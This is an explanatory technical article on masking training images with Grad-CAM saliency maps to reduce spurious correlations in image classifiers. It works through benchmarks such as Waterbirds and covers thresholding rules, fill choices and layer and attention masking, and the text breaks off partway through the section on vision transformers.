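# Masking images with Grad-CAM before retraining a classifier, and the risk of hiding the evidence the task needs

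## Spurious correlations, and why one would mask the input

In image classification, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between an image's label and something in the image that does not determine the label. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset on which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A classifier can therefore be right on 95% of the training images by using only the background, but it will then label a gull in a forest a landbird.

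Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the correlation deliberately. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, they cut the birds out of CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with an outline of every bird, and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. Because they controlled the pasting, they could also make a test set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that the background doesn't predict the kind of bird.

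Here the background is the *spurious feature*, a part or property of the image that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The bird is the *task-relevant region*, the part of the image that determines the label, often called "core" or "causal".

Ordinary training has no term that favours the bird. Its technical name is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), and it picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training images:

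$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the penalty for a bad prediction. An error on a blurred photograph and an error caused by the water count the same. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, add that training tends to settle on simple solutions, and that spurious cues are often the simple ones: the colour of grass takes less network capacity to detect than the features that make a cow look like a cow.

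### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The failure only shows up once one splits the data. A *group* is one combination of label and spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four of them, and *worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Take 1,000 training images, half of each kind of bird, and a classifier that uses the background alone:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
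| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 475 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The average is 95% and the worst-group accuracy is 0%. Now take another classifier that uses only the bird and gets 94% right in every group. Its average is one point lower and its worst-group accuracy is 94 points higher. Anyone who chooses between the two by average accuracy takes the one that cannot recognise a bird. (ERM minimises a loss and does not count errors, but the pull is the same.)

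The table simplifies the real dataset, which has 4,795 training images. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. These are about 5% of the waterbirds, so landbirds must outnumber waterbirds by roughly three to one.

Real networks are also less extreme than the background-only classifier. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with ERM and got 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% in the worst group. So the network did use the bird, but not enough. Its training accuracy was 100% in every group, presumably because it had memorised the few images that broke the correlation, so the problem did not show in its training accuracy.

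Average accuracy on this benchmark depends on how the groups are weighted. The test set is balanced, so the background-only classifier would score 50% on it. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, which gives the same predictions a score of 95%.

### Two opposite ways to use a saliency map

Some remedies change the training objective instead of the images. Sagawa and colleagues studied group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, whereas ERM minimises the average loss. Combined with a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. It requires a group label on every training image, so somebody has to know in advance that the background is the problem and then annotate it.

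Masking might avoid that drawback. If it removes the lakes and forests from every picture, the 475 waterbirds on water and the 25 on land become the same kind of image, and the training data no longer contains the background correlation.

Another reason to mask the pixels, rather than intervene inside the network, is that traces of a visual cue can spread to other locations as the network processes the image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran pairs of images through a classifier, one with a cue and one without it. At each layer in turn, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers, but mostly stopped working in later layers, after the traces had spread. They used the image with the cue removed from the pixels as the standard for full removal. They warn, however,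 that indiscriminate changes in the earliest layers may disrupt useful processing, and their own method picks a layer for each image.

If nobody has outlined the bird, one can use a *saliency map* to choose what to mask. This is a heat map that scores how much each image region contributed to a trained model's output. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, computes one from the activations and gradients of a layer inside the network.

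The method is to train a classifier with ERM, compute a saliency map for each training image, use the map to mask the image, and train again on the masked images. But the map can be used to choose the mask in two opposite ways.

A *hide-mask* removes the most salient region and leaves the rest visible. This makes sense if the model's strongest evidence is the spurious feature and the rest of the image still contains enough to determine the label. The best-known example is MaskTune, which fine-tunes an ERM model on such images. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues make a slightly looser argument, that hiding the first clues the network learned, spurious or not, forces it to learn others. They expect a model with a broader set of clues to perform better when some are missing.

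A *keep-mask* leaves only the most salient region visible. This relies on the opposite assumption, that the model's strongest evidence already comes from the task-relevant region and that the spurious feature lies outside it and has a weaker influence.

On Waterbirds, if the Grad-CAM map highlights the water, a hide-mask removes the water and leaves the bird, so retraining may help. If the map highlights the bird, the same mask leaves only the water, and retraining teaches the classifier the shortcut it was meant to remove. A keep-mask has the opposite effect in each case. The map alone is not enough to tell which case applies, because it scores contribution to the output, and a spurious feature can contribute as much as any other.

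Whether saliency is higher on the part of an image that determines the label or on the spurious part depends on the dataset. Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, measured average saliency in models trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM). They found more of it on the bird than on the background in Waterbirds, but more on the spurious half in Dominoes, a dataset of stacked image pairs.

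### The benchmarks

The datasets below all have a known spurious feature, but a mask could separate it from the evidence for the label much more cleanly in some than in others.

Waterbirds is one of the easy datasets in this respect, because the bird has an outline and everything outside it is background. Wang and Lu still used it as one of their two main benchmarks in November 2026. A harsher version removes the 5% of training images in which background and label disagree. The supplement to *AIM*, which presents a method for learning masks, reports that ConvNeXt-tiny, a small modern convolutional network, reaches 81.6% worst-group accuracy after training on the usual version and 39.6% after training on the harsher one. Those few exceptions evidently raise worst-group accuracy a great deal, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

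Two other benchmarks swap the backgrounds of CUB but keep all 200 species as classes. For TravelingBirds, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) pairs each species with its own type of scene in training and shuffles the pairing at test time; a standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images. Waterbird200 uses the original CUB photographs for training, with no artificial correlation, and the pasted backgrounds of Waterbirds for testing. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023) reports that the accuracy of a ConvNeXt-B classifier with a frozen backbone (only the last layer trained) fell from 88.0% on the original backgrounds to 66.0% on the new ones. So natural photographs carry a background bias even without an artificial correlation.

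MetaShift, from Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, sorts everyday photographs by what else is in the picture. Its cat-and-dog task comes in two versions that are easy to confuse:

- In the indoor/outdoor version, most training cats are indoors and most training dogs outdoors, and the test set is balanced. As the share of exceptions among the 1,700 training images went from 12% to 1%, the worst-group accuracy of ERM went from 71.5% to 56.2%.
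- In the shelf version, the cats come with sofas and beds, the dogs with other objects such as benches and bikes, and the test animals with shelves. Liang and Zou tested only on dogs, and ERM trained with the bench and bike dogs got 35.7% of them right. The split in *HSFM* (2026), a paper on robust classification, has 611 cats and 512 dogs for training and tests on 201 cats and 259 dogs.

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a MetaShift test set with only indoor backgrounds, which makes dogs the hard class.

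ImageNet-9 is a subset of the ImageNet photo collection with nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. For *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut out the foregrounds and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The new background comes from another image of the same class in the Mixed-Same set, and from an image of a random class in Mixed-Rand. The *background gap* is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both sets contain the same cut-and-paste artefacts, so the subtraction mostly cancels their effect and leaves that of a misleading background. Xiao and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes alone. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the object removed, still reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. A model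 can also have a small gap because it does badly on Mixed-Same, so a small gap alone doesn't show that the model copes well with misleading backgrounds.

Dominoes is an artificial dataset in which each image is two small pictures stacked vertically. In the version that *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) calls MNIST-CIFAR, the top half is a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half is a car or a truck. The vehicle determines the label, but the digit also agrees with it in, say, 95% of the training images. The dataset is convenient for checking a mask because the border runs through the middle, so we know whether each pixel is spurious or task-relevant. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on a balanced test set and also on a "core-only" set, where a black rectangle replaces the digit.

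SIIM-ACR is a medical example. It consists of 12,047 chest X-rays, 2,669 of them with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). According to *Clinical Domain Knowledge-Derived Template Improves Post Hoc AI Explanations in Pneumothorax Classification* (2024), the positive images come with pixel-level outlines of the lesion. The spurious feature is the drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) supplied labels for which images show a drain in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most pneumothorax X-rays contain a drain, so those patients are already in treatment. The classifier in that study did far worse on the patients without a drain, who most need the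 diagnosis.

Results on SIIM-ACR are usually reported as AUC rather than accuracy. AUC is the probability that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a network with ERM on CheXpert, another X-ray collection. Its AUC was 0.995 on images where a drain and a pneumothorax were both present or both absent, but 0.23 on images with only one of them. The second figure is far below chance because the network tended to score patients with a drain and no pneumothorax above patients with a pneumothorax and no drain. Recalibrating the scores separately for patients with and without a drain brought both AUCs to 0.73. So the network had also learned real signs of the disease, and much of the problem could be corrected here without a mask, although the correction required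 knowing at test time who had a drain.

Masking is harder to apply to CelebA hair colour, where the task is to classify photographs of celebrities as blond or dark-haired. The spurious feature is gender, as only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images (0.85%) show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average accuracy for ERM and 41.1% in the worst group. Masking the background would not remove the cues to gender, which are on the face itself and perhaps in the hairstyle. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues distinguish *spurious parts*, such as a background, from *spurious attributes*, such as the colour of a digit, which belong to the object of interest. They designed their method for spurious parts only.

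## From a Grad-CAM map to a mask

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, where each convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids called *activation maps* or *channels*. A channel has high values where the image contains the kind of pattern it responds to, which in a deep layer may be something like a beak or a stretch of water. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each channel by its effect on the score of one class, then adds up the weighted channels.

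### Computing the map

1. Choose a class $c$ and a layer. The usual choice is the last convolutional layer, because its channels respond to fairly abstract patterns and still record where in the image they are. The fully connected layers that follow in many networks lose the positions. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers located objects progressively worse.
2. Run the image through the network and take $y^c$, the score of the class before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every activation $A^k_{ij}$, where $k$ is the channel and $(i,j)$ the position. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that activation grew slightly.
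3. Average the gradients of each channel over its $Z$ positions. The average is the channel's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the results.
5. Set negative values to zero. This operation is called ReLU, and with it the map is

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

6. Enlarge the map to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly.

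The ReLU in step 5 matters because it removes negative values. These mark places where the features lower the class score, often because they belong to an object of another class. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the maps by drawing a box around the largest highlighted segment and comparing it with the object's true position in ImageNet photographs. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

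For a small example, suppose that the layer has only two channels of 3×3 values, and that step 3 has produced a weight of 0.5 for channel 1 and −0.2 for channel 2:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&3\\0&2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The weighted sum and the map after the ReLU are

$$0.5A^1-0.2A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&0.3&-0.6\\0&-0.4&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad L^c=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\1&0.3&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

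The largest activation in the layer is the 5 in the bottom right corner, but the map is zero there because channel 2 has a negative weight for the class. The map is highest in the top left cell.

Grad-CAM applies each channel's weight equally at every position. This is why it can highlight regions that have no influence on the output, as Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau showed in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024).

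### XGradCAM

MaskTune and Decompose-and-Compose both use a variant called XGradCAM, which changes only step 3. Both papers cite Selvaraju and colleagues for it, but it comes from Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*. They replaced the plain average of the gradients with a weighted one, so that a gradient counts for more where the channel is active:

$$\tilde\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\frac{A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{p,q}A_{pq}^k}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

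Their reason comes from an identity that holds when a network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs. The class score is then exactly the sum of every activation times its gradient, plus a remainder that depends on the bias terms of later layers. With the weights above, each channel's total contribution to the map (before the ReLU in step 5) equals its share of that sum, which is generally not true with plain averages.

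Suppose the gradients behind the weight of channel 1 were

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0.5\\1&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradients still have a plain average of 0.5. XGradCAM gives channel 1 a weight of 1 because the gradient is 1 at all four positions where the channel is active. The channel's activations add up to 9, as do their products with the gradients. The XGradCAM map contains all 9, whereas the Grad-CAM map contains only 4.5.

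The argument leaves out the remainder and some interactions between channels. Fu and colleagues measured both on 1,000 images and found them small on average in the last spatial layers of five standard networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101, but large in shallow layers. So the justification holds for the last spatial layer, which is the one people normally use. In their code, the two methods differ by a few lines, one of which adds a millionth to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a channel's activations are all zero.

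The difference between the two methods disappears at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet. The network averages each channel over all positions and passes the averages to a linear layer, so the gradient of a class score is the same at every position in a channel, and a weighted average of the gradients equals the plain average. MaskTune and Decompose-and-Compose both used a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, so for maps from that layer it doesn't matter which method they used. The choice can matter in a network like VGG, which has several fully connected layers after the last convolution.

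### Predicted class or true class

When the classifier is wrong about an image, the maps for the predicted class and the true class can be very different. For example, if it labels a landbird on water a waterbird, the "waterbird" map highlights whatever supported the mistake, probably the water, while the "landbird" map highlights the evidence for the right answer, probably the bird. The choice of class can therefore determine whether a hide-mask removes the water or the bird.

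With two classes the maps can even be exact opposites. Some networks have a single output, and its negative serves as the score of the other class. Switching the class then flips the sign of every gradient. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.2, and the map becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0.6\\0&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The peak has moved from the top left corner to the bottom right, and no cell is positive in both maps. Selvaraju and colleagues deliberately use the same sign flip to produce what they call counterfactual explanations, which highlight the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the original class.

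Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues compute the map for the class with the highest score, whatever the true label is, because they want to hide what the model relied on. Their printed formula uses the true label instead, so anyone who implements MaskTune from the formula alone gets a different map on misclassified images. An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows why the predicted class is useful here. They trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from a search engine, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. In examples where the network mistook a doctor for a nurse, the maps highlighted the face and hairstyle, so a hide-mask made from them would have covered the spurious feature.

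However, only the training images get masked. If the network classifies all of them correctly, as the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues did on Waterbirds, the two maps are the same for every image. The choice of class matters when early stopping or strong regularisation leaves some training errors.

### Thresholds

To get a hide-mask from the map, MaskTune applies a threshold $\tau$. The mask is 1 where the map is at or below $\tau$, and 0 where it is above. Multiplying the image $x$ by the mask then removes the most salient region:

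$$\hat x = \mathbb{1}[L^c \le \tau]\odot x$$

A fixed number would not work well as a threshold, because the scale of the map varies from image to image. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues therefore compute $\tau$ separately for each image from the mean and standard deviation of its map. They tried the mean alone and the mean plus one, two or three standard deviations. The map in the example has a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.67, which gives:

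| Threshold | Value | Cells hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.48 | 3 |
| Mean + 1 SD | 1.15 | 1 |
| Mean + 2 SD | 1.82 | 1 |
| Mean + 3 SD | 2.49 | 0 |

They settled on a threshold of the mean plus two standard deviations, which they found generally worked better. The two lower thresholds removed much of the image, and the highest removed very little. A mask that is too small barely affects the model's behaviour, while one that is too large may remove so much useful evidence that the model cannot fit even the training data.

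The mask depends on details of the computation. In the example, skipping the ReLU keeps the negative values, which lowers the mean to 0.26 and raises the standard deviation to 0.88. The threshold of two standard deviations above the mean is then 2.02, just above the highest cell, so the mask hides nothing.

The rule also limits how much of an image a mask can hide. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the cells all have the same value $h$ and the rest are zero. The mean is $ph$ and the standard deviation is $h\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the high cells exceed the mean plus $k$ standard deviations only if

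$$p < \frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

This case lets the mask hide the most cells, and by Cantelli's inequality the same limit holds for a map of any shape. With a threshold one standard deviation above the mean, the mask hides less than half of the map. At two standard deviations it hides less than 20%, and at three less than 10%, so on a nine-cell map a threshold at three can never hide anything. On a 7×7 map, the mask can hide at most 24, 9 and 4 cells at these three thresholds.

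That is a serious restriction for a spurious feature as large as a background. If water fills half of the picture and the map is equally high all over it and zero elsewhere, the threshold of two standard deviations above the mean is one and a half times the height of the map, so all of the water stays. If the map has a sharp peak somewhere in the water, the mask removes the peak and leaves the rest. So on Waterbirds, a MaskTune mask can cover a patch of the background but not all of it. The rule is much better suited to a small, concentrated cue, such as the blue square that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues put in the corner of handwritten digits for one of their tests.

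### Other fixed rules

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also tried three alternatives before choosing their threshold:

- **Top-K.** This rule sorts the cells and hides the $K$ most salient ones. Every image then loses the same area, which makes the strength of the masking easy to control. But the rule hides $K$ cells even when no region stands out. It also has to break ties: with $K=2$ in the example, one of the two cells with a value of 1 goes and the other stays, for no good reason.
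- **A mean over the whole training set.** A single threshold for all images hides more in those with strong maps and may hide nothing in those with weak ones. If the mean over the dataset were 1.5, the example would lose its top left cell, but an image with the same map at half the strength would lose none.
- **Soft masks.** Without a threshold, one can dim each region in proportion to its saliency. One way is to divide the map by its maximum and multiply the image by one minus the result. In the example this removes the top left cell completely, dims the two cells next to it by half and the centre by 15%, and leaves the others alone. The drawback is that a dimmed cue is still there, and a network can presumably still learn to recognise water at half its brightness.

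The threshold can also be a fixed fraction of the map's maximum. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% to draw boxes around objects, and a low threshold made sense because they wanted to enclose the whole object. In the example, the threshold would be 0.3, with three cells above it and the centre cell equal to it. Using this threshold to hide pixels would remove far more of the image than MaskTune does.

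### The elbow rule

All of these rules depend only on the values in the map. The *adaptive masking* of Decompose-and-Compose also takes into account how the model reacts when parts of the image disappear. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues start from the other end, with the least salient pixels, and go on removing more until the classifier begins to fail. For each image they

1. compute the XGradCAM map of the trained ERM model;
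2. mask the 20% of pixels with the lowest saliency, then 40%, 60% and 80%, and each time compute the model's loss on the true label;
3. plot the loss against the masked share, including the unmasked image at 0%;
4. find the elbow of the curve, where it turns from nearly flat to steep, and mask that share of the pixels.

The reasoning is that the loss should hardly change while the mask covers pixels the model doesn't use, and should jump once the mask reaches pixels the model does use. The pixels still visible at this elbow form a keep-mask, and inverting it gives a hide-mask.

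With only five points, somebody has to define what the elbow is. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues use an existing algorithm called Kneedle. It smooths the curve, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, and looks for the point that deviates most from the straight line between the two ends. With some invented losses, and leaving out the smoothing:

| Pixels masked | Loss | Masked share, rescaled | Loss, rescaled | Difference |
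| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference peaks at 60%. Kneedle accepts a peak only if the difference then drops far enough before the next peak. The required drop is a sensitivity setting times the average spacing of the rescaled points, which is 0.25 here. With the setting at 1, the difference has to fall below 0.42. It falls to 0, so the elbow is at 60% and the keep-mask retains the most salient 40% of the image.

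If each cell of the 3×3 map is treated as a uniform block, a 60% mask removes the five cells with zero saliency and two fifths of the centre cell. The three strongest cells and the rest of the centre stay visible. An 80% mask would also remove the rest of the centre and more than half the area of the two cells with a value of 1.

The method's pseudocode also includes a completely masked image, but the supplement leaves it out because hiding everything raises the loss trivially. Without that image, when the loss rises throughout, the first and last points both lie on the straight line, so the elbow can only be at 20%, 40% or 60% masking. A keep-mask then always retains at least 40% of the image. If the bird fills a tenth of the image, at least three quarters of what remains visible is background, even when the map is perfect. An inverted mask hides between 40% and 80% of the image, so it can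 cover a large background, which MaskTune's threshold cannot.

The rule needs an image on which the model's loss is already low. Otherwise the pixels that the model relies on may be evidence for the wrong class, and removing them could lower the loss, so the curve would have no meaningful elbow. The rule also needs five passes through the network per image, while thresholding the map needs none beyond those that produce the map. Since the ERM model stays fixed, Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues compute all masks once, before retraining. The loss also depends on what replaces the masked pixels, and an unnatural fill could raise it by itself.

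### From cells to pixels

A ResNet-50 reduces a 224×224 image to a 7×7 grid in its last convolutional layer. Each cell of the map therefore stands for a square of 32×32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels, about 2% of the image. MaskTune can hide at most nine of these cells, or 9,216 pixels. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a 14×14 grid, so each cell stands for 16×16 pixels.

Objects thinner than a cell are a problem at either resolution. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the result missed some bicycles, and they suspected that a 14×14 map was too coarse for such thin shapes. A chest drain on an X-ray is also thin, so a mask made of 32-pixel squares can't hide it without also hiding the lung on both sides.

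A mask made of whole Grad-CAM cells may not be able to follow even a simple boundary. In a Dominoes image scaled to 224×224, the border between digit and vehicle is at pixel 112, three and a half cells from the top of a 7×7 map. The middle row of cells covers the bottom of the digit and the top of the vehicle, so the mask cannot separate the two exactly. On a 14×14 map, the mask can separate them because the border falls between two rows.

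Enlarging the map makes it look smoother but adds no detail. The mask still depends on whether the threshold is applied before or after enlarging. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues apply the threshold to the coarse map and then enlarge the mask. If they copy each value into its square, the hidden region consists of whole cells. In the 3×3 example with cells of 32 pixels, it would reach 16 pixels to the right of the centre of the top left cell. If the map is first enlarged by bilinear interpolation, the values fall gradually from 2 at that centre to 1 at the centre of the next cell. They cross the same threshold of 1.82 after about 6 pixels, so the hidden region is much smaller.

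## What replaces the hidden region, and where the mask is applied

A convolutional network needs a number at every pixel, so a mask has to fill the hidden region with something, and the network processes that fill like any other part of the image. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, showed that the fill can badly distort predictions. They blacked out 16×16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and classified the results with an ordinary ResNet-50. When half of the patches were blacked out at random, its predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes such as maze, carton and crossword puzzle, which scattered black squares resemble. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with what was still visible. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss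 of evidence cannot be the main cause.

### The outline of the mask

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, separate three effects of a mask: it removes content, adds a new colour, and introduces an outline. To measure the effect of the outline, they covered the labelled object in ImageNet photographs with a mask of exactly the same shape. They then cut that mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the area and colour but left an outline that no longer resembled the object. Comparing the two masks, they found that a ResNet-50 could partly recognise objects like sunglasses and obelisks from the shape of the black or grey region. The colour could also mislead the model, which often labelled a prairie grouse a black grouse when the bird was blacked out.

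The mask's outline matters more when the network trains on the masked images, because the network can then learn the outline as a feature. If a black bar of the same shape covers every drain in a set of chest X-rays, the bar predicts the label as well as the drain did, and retraining would replace one shortcut with another. Adding similar bars to the X-rays without a drain would break the correlation between bar and label. The blue square in the corner of handwritten digits is easier to hide, since a black fill is invisible against their black background. A mask made of coarse Grad-CAM cells reveals little about the shape of what it covers, but its position may still correlate with the label.

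### Choosing a fill

MaskTune multiplies the image by the mask, so the hidden pixels become zero. Most pipelines also normalise the image by subtracting the dataset's mean colour and dividing by the standard deviation, and the colour that zero represents depends on which step comes first. If the mask is applied after normalisation, zero is the mean colour, which on ImageNet is a dull grey. If it is applied before, zero is black, which the usual ImageNet constants then convert to about −2.1 in the red channel, the lowest value that channel can take.

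There is an argument for the mean colour in Singh, Yu and colleagues (2018), *Hide-and-Seek*, which presents a method that trains on images with randomly hidden patches and tests on whole images. A filter in the first convolutional layer computes a weighted sum of pixels. If every hidden pixel has the mean colour $\mu$, the sum over a hidden patch equals the expected sum over a visible one:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i^\top x_i\Big]=\sum_i w_i^\top \mu$$

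where $x_i$ is a pixel and $w_i$ the filter's weights for it. The average output of the first layer therefore stays the same in training and testing.

However, only the average matches. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour has an average output of zero on both a photograph and a flat grey patch. But its individual outputs on the photograph are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so their average after a ReLU is positive, while on the grey patch it is still zero. The second layer therefore receives different input in the two cases. Singh and colleagues also argue that the artificial edges around a hidden patch carry no information about the label. That holds for their patches, which move at random in every epoch, but a saliency mask depends on the content of the image, so its edges may carry such information.

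Grey is a slightly better fill than black. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed random 16×16 patches from ImageNet photographs until nothing was left. ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all the amounts removed, was 18.1% with black and 24.0% with grey. Jain and colleagues tried the mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel, and got results close to those for black.

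Blur looks more natural and caused less bias in tests by Jain and colleagues, but it doesn't remove everything. After blurring entire photographs, they could still roughly tell the classes by eye. This is a serious drawback for a hide-mask on Waterbirds, because a blurred lake is still blue. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) deal with the same weakness by mixing the blurred copy with a second copy of the image that they warped, flipped and recoloured. They used the mixture to find which pixels are enough to preserve a frozen network's output, but did not retrain a classifier on it.

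A generative model can also fill the gap with something plausible. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if the mask hides a dog's snout, the model may put the snout back. It could presumably do the same with the water behind a duck. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) adds that such fills can introduce artefacts.

The remaining option is to fill the gap with patches from other images. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned CLIP, a large pretrained model, on ImageNet and measured its average accuracy on five test sets with unfamiliar kinds of images:

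| What the mask hides | Patches dropped, no fill | Patches from one other image | Patches from several images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most salient patches | 51.9% | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Least salient patches | 51.1% | 52.6% | 51.1% |
| Random patches | 51.2% | 52.7% | 51.9% |

The same procedure without any mask gave 51.3%. The proposed explanation for the benefit is that a mask rarely covers the whole object, and patches from other images disguise the parts left visible. When the mask hides the context instead, the new patches supply a conflicting background. The gains are small and come from distillation (training the network to imitate the pretrained model's features on the masked images), so they may not carry over to retraining with the original labels. The patches are also chosen without regard to their content, so they can introduce an object of another class.

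The colour of the fill matters less once the network has trained on it. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions then changed much less when patches were removed. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's removal test, a ResNet-50 trained with grey patches averaged 72.3% with a grey fill, though it could still use the outline of the filled area. So for masked retraining, an unnatural colour is a problem mainly at steps that run the original classifier on masked images, such as the elbow rule.

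### Layer masking in convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi also propose a method, *layer masking*, that does without a fixed fill. The mask travels through the network along with the activations, and each layer computes its output from the visible part. For a convolution with a kernel of width $k$:

1. Set the hidden cells to zero.
2. Fill the hidden cells next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours. If a hidden cell touches visible cells with the values 4, 5 and 9, it gets a 6. Repeat this $k$ times, each time starting from the cells just filled, so that the padding is as wide as the kernel.
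3. Apply the convolution.
4. Update the mask. An output cell counts as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible. Under a stricter rule the visible area would shrink at every layer and soon vanish.

Layers that treat each cell separately, such as ReLU, leave the mask unchanged. The network ends by averaging each channel over all positions, and the method divides this average by the visible share. This keeps a heavily masked image from producing weak features just because much of it is missing.

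With layer masking, ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of the input removed in random patches, without retraining. In the removal test above, it averaged 57.7%, compared with 24.0% for grey. The padding in step 2 is essential because without it, the abrupt change from image to zeros activates the filters that respond to edges. Averaged over several patch shapes and orders of removal, the full method scored 56.0%, the version with zeros instead of neighbour averages scored 45.0%, and a plain grey fill scored 44.0%.

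Layer masking was also the least sensitive to the outline in the broken-mask test. But on the ResNet-50 trained with grey patches, it averaged 60.5%, well below the grey fill. Balasubramanian and Feizi designed it for explaining a network that cannot be retrained, and they suggest only in passing that it might help methods like MaskTune.

### Attention masks in vision transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a vector called a *token*. Its attention layers update every token with a weighted average of information from all tokens. These layers work without a complete grid of patches, so one can delete the tokens of the hidden patches and run the network on the rest. Jain and colleagues found that this removed most of the missingness bias and worked better than blacking out the same patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in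 Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies but ViTs classify correctly after discarding the hidden tokens.

An attention mask does the same job without changing the number of tokens. In their paper on two-stage transformers, Aniraj and colleagues add a matrix $M$ to the attention scores in every layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}+M\Big)V,\qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if token } i \text{ or token } j \text{ is hidden}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

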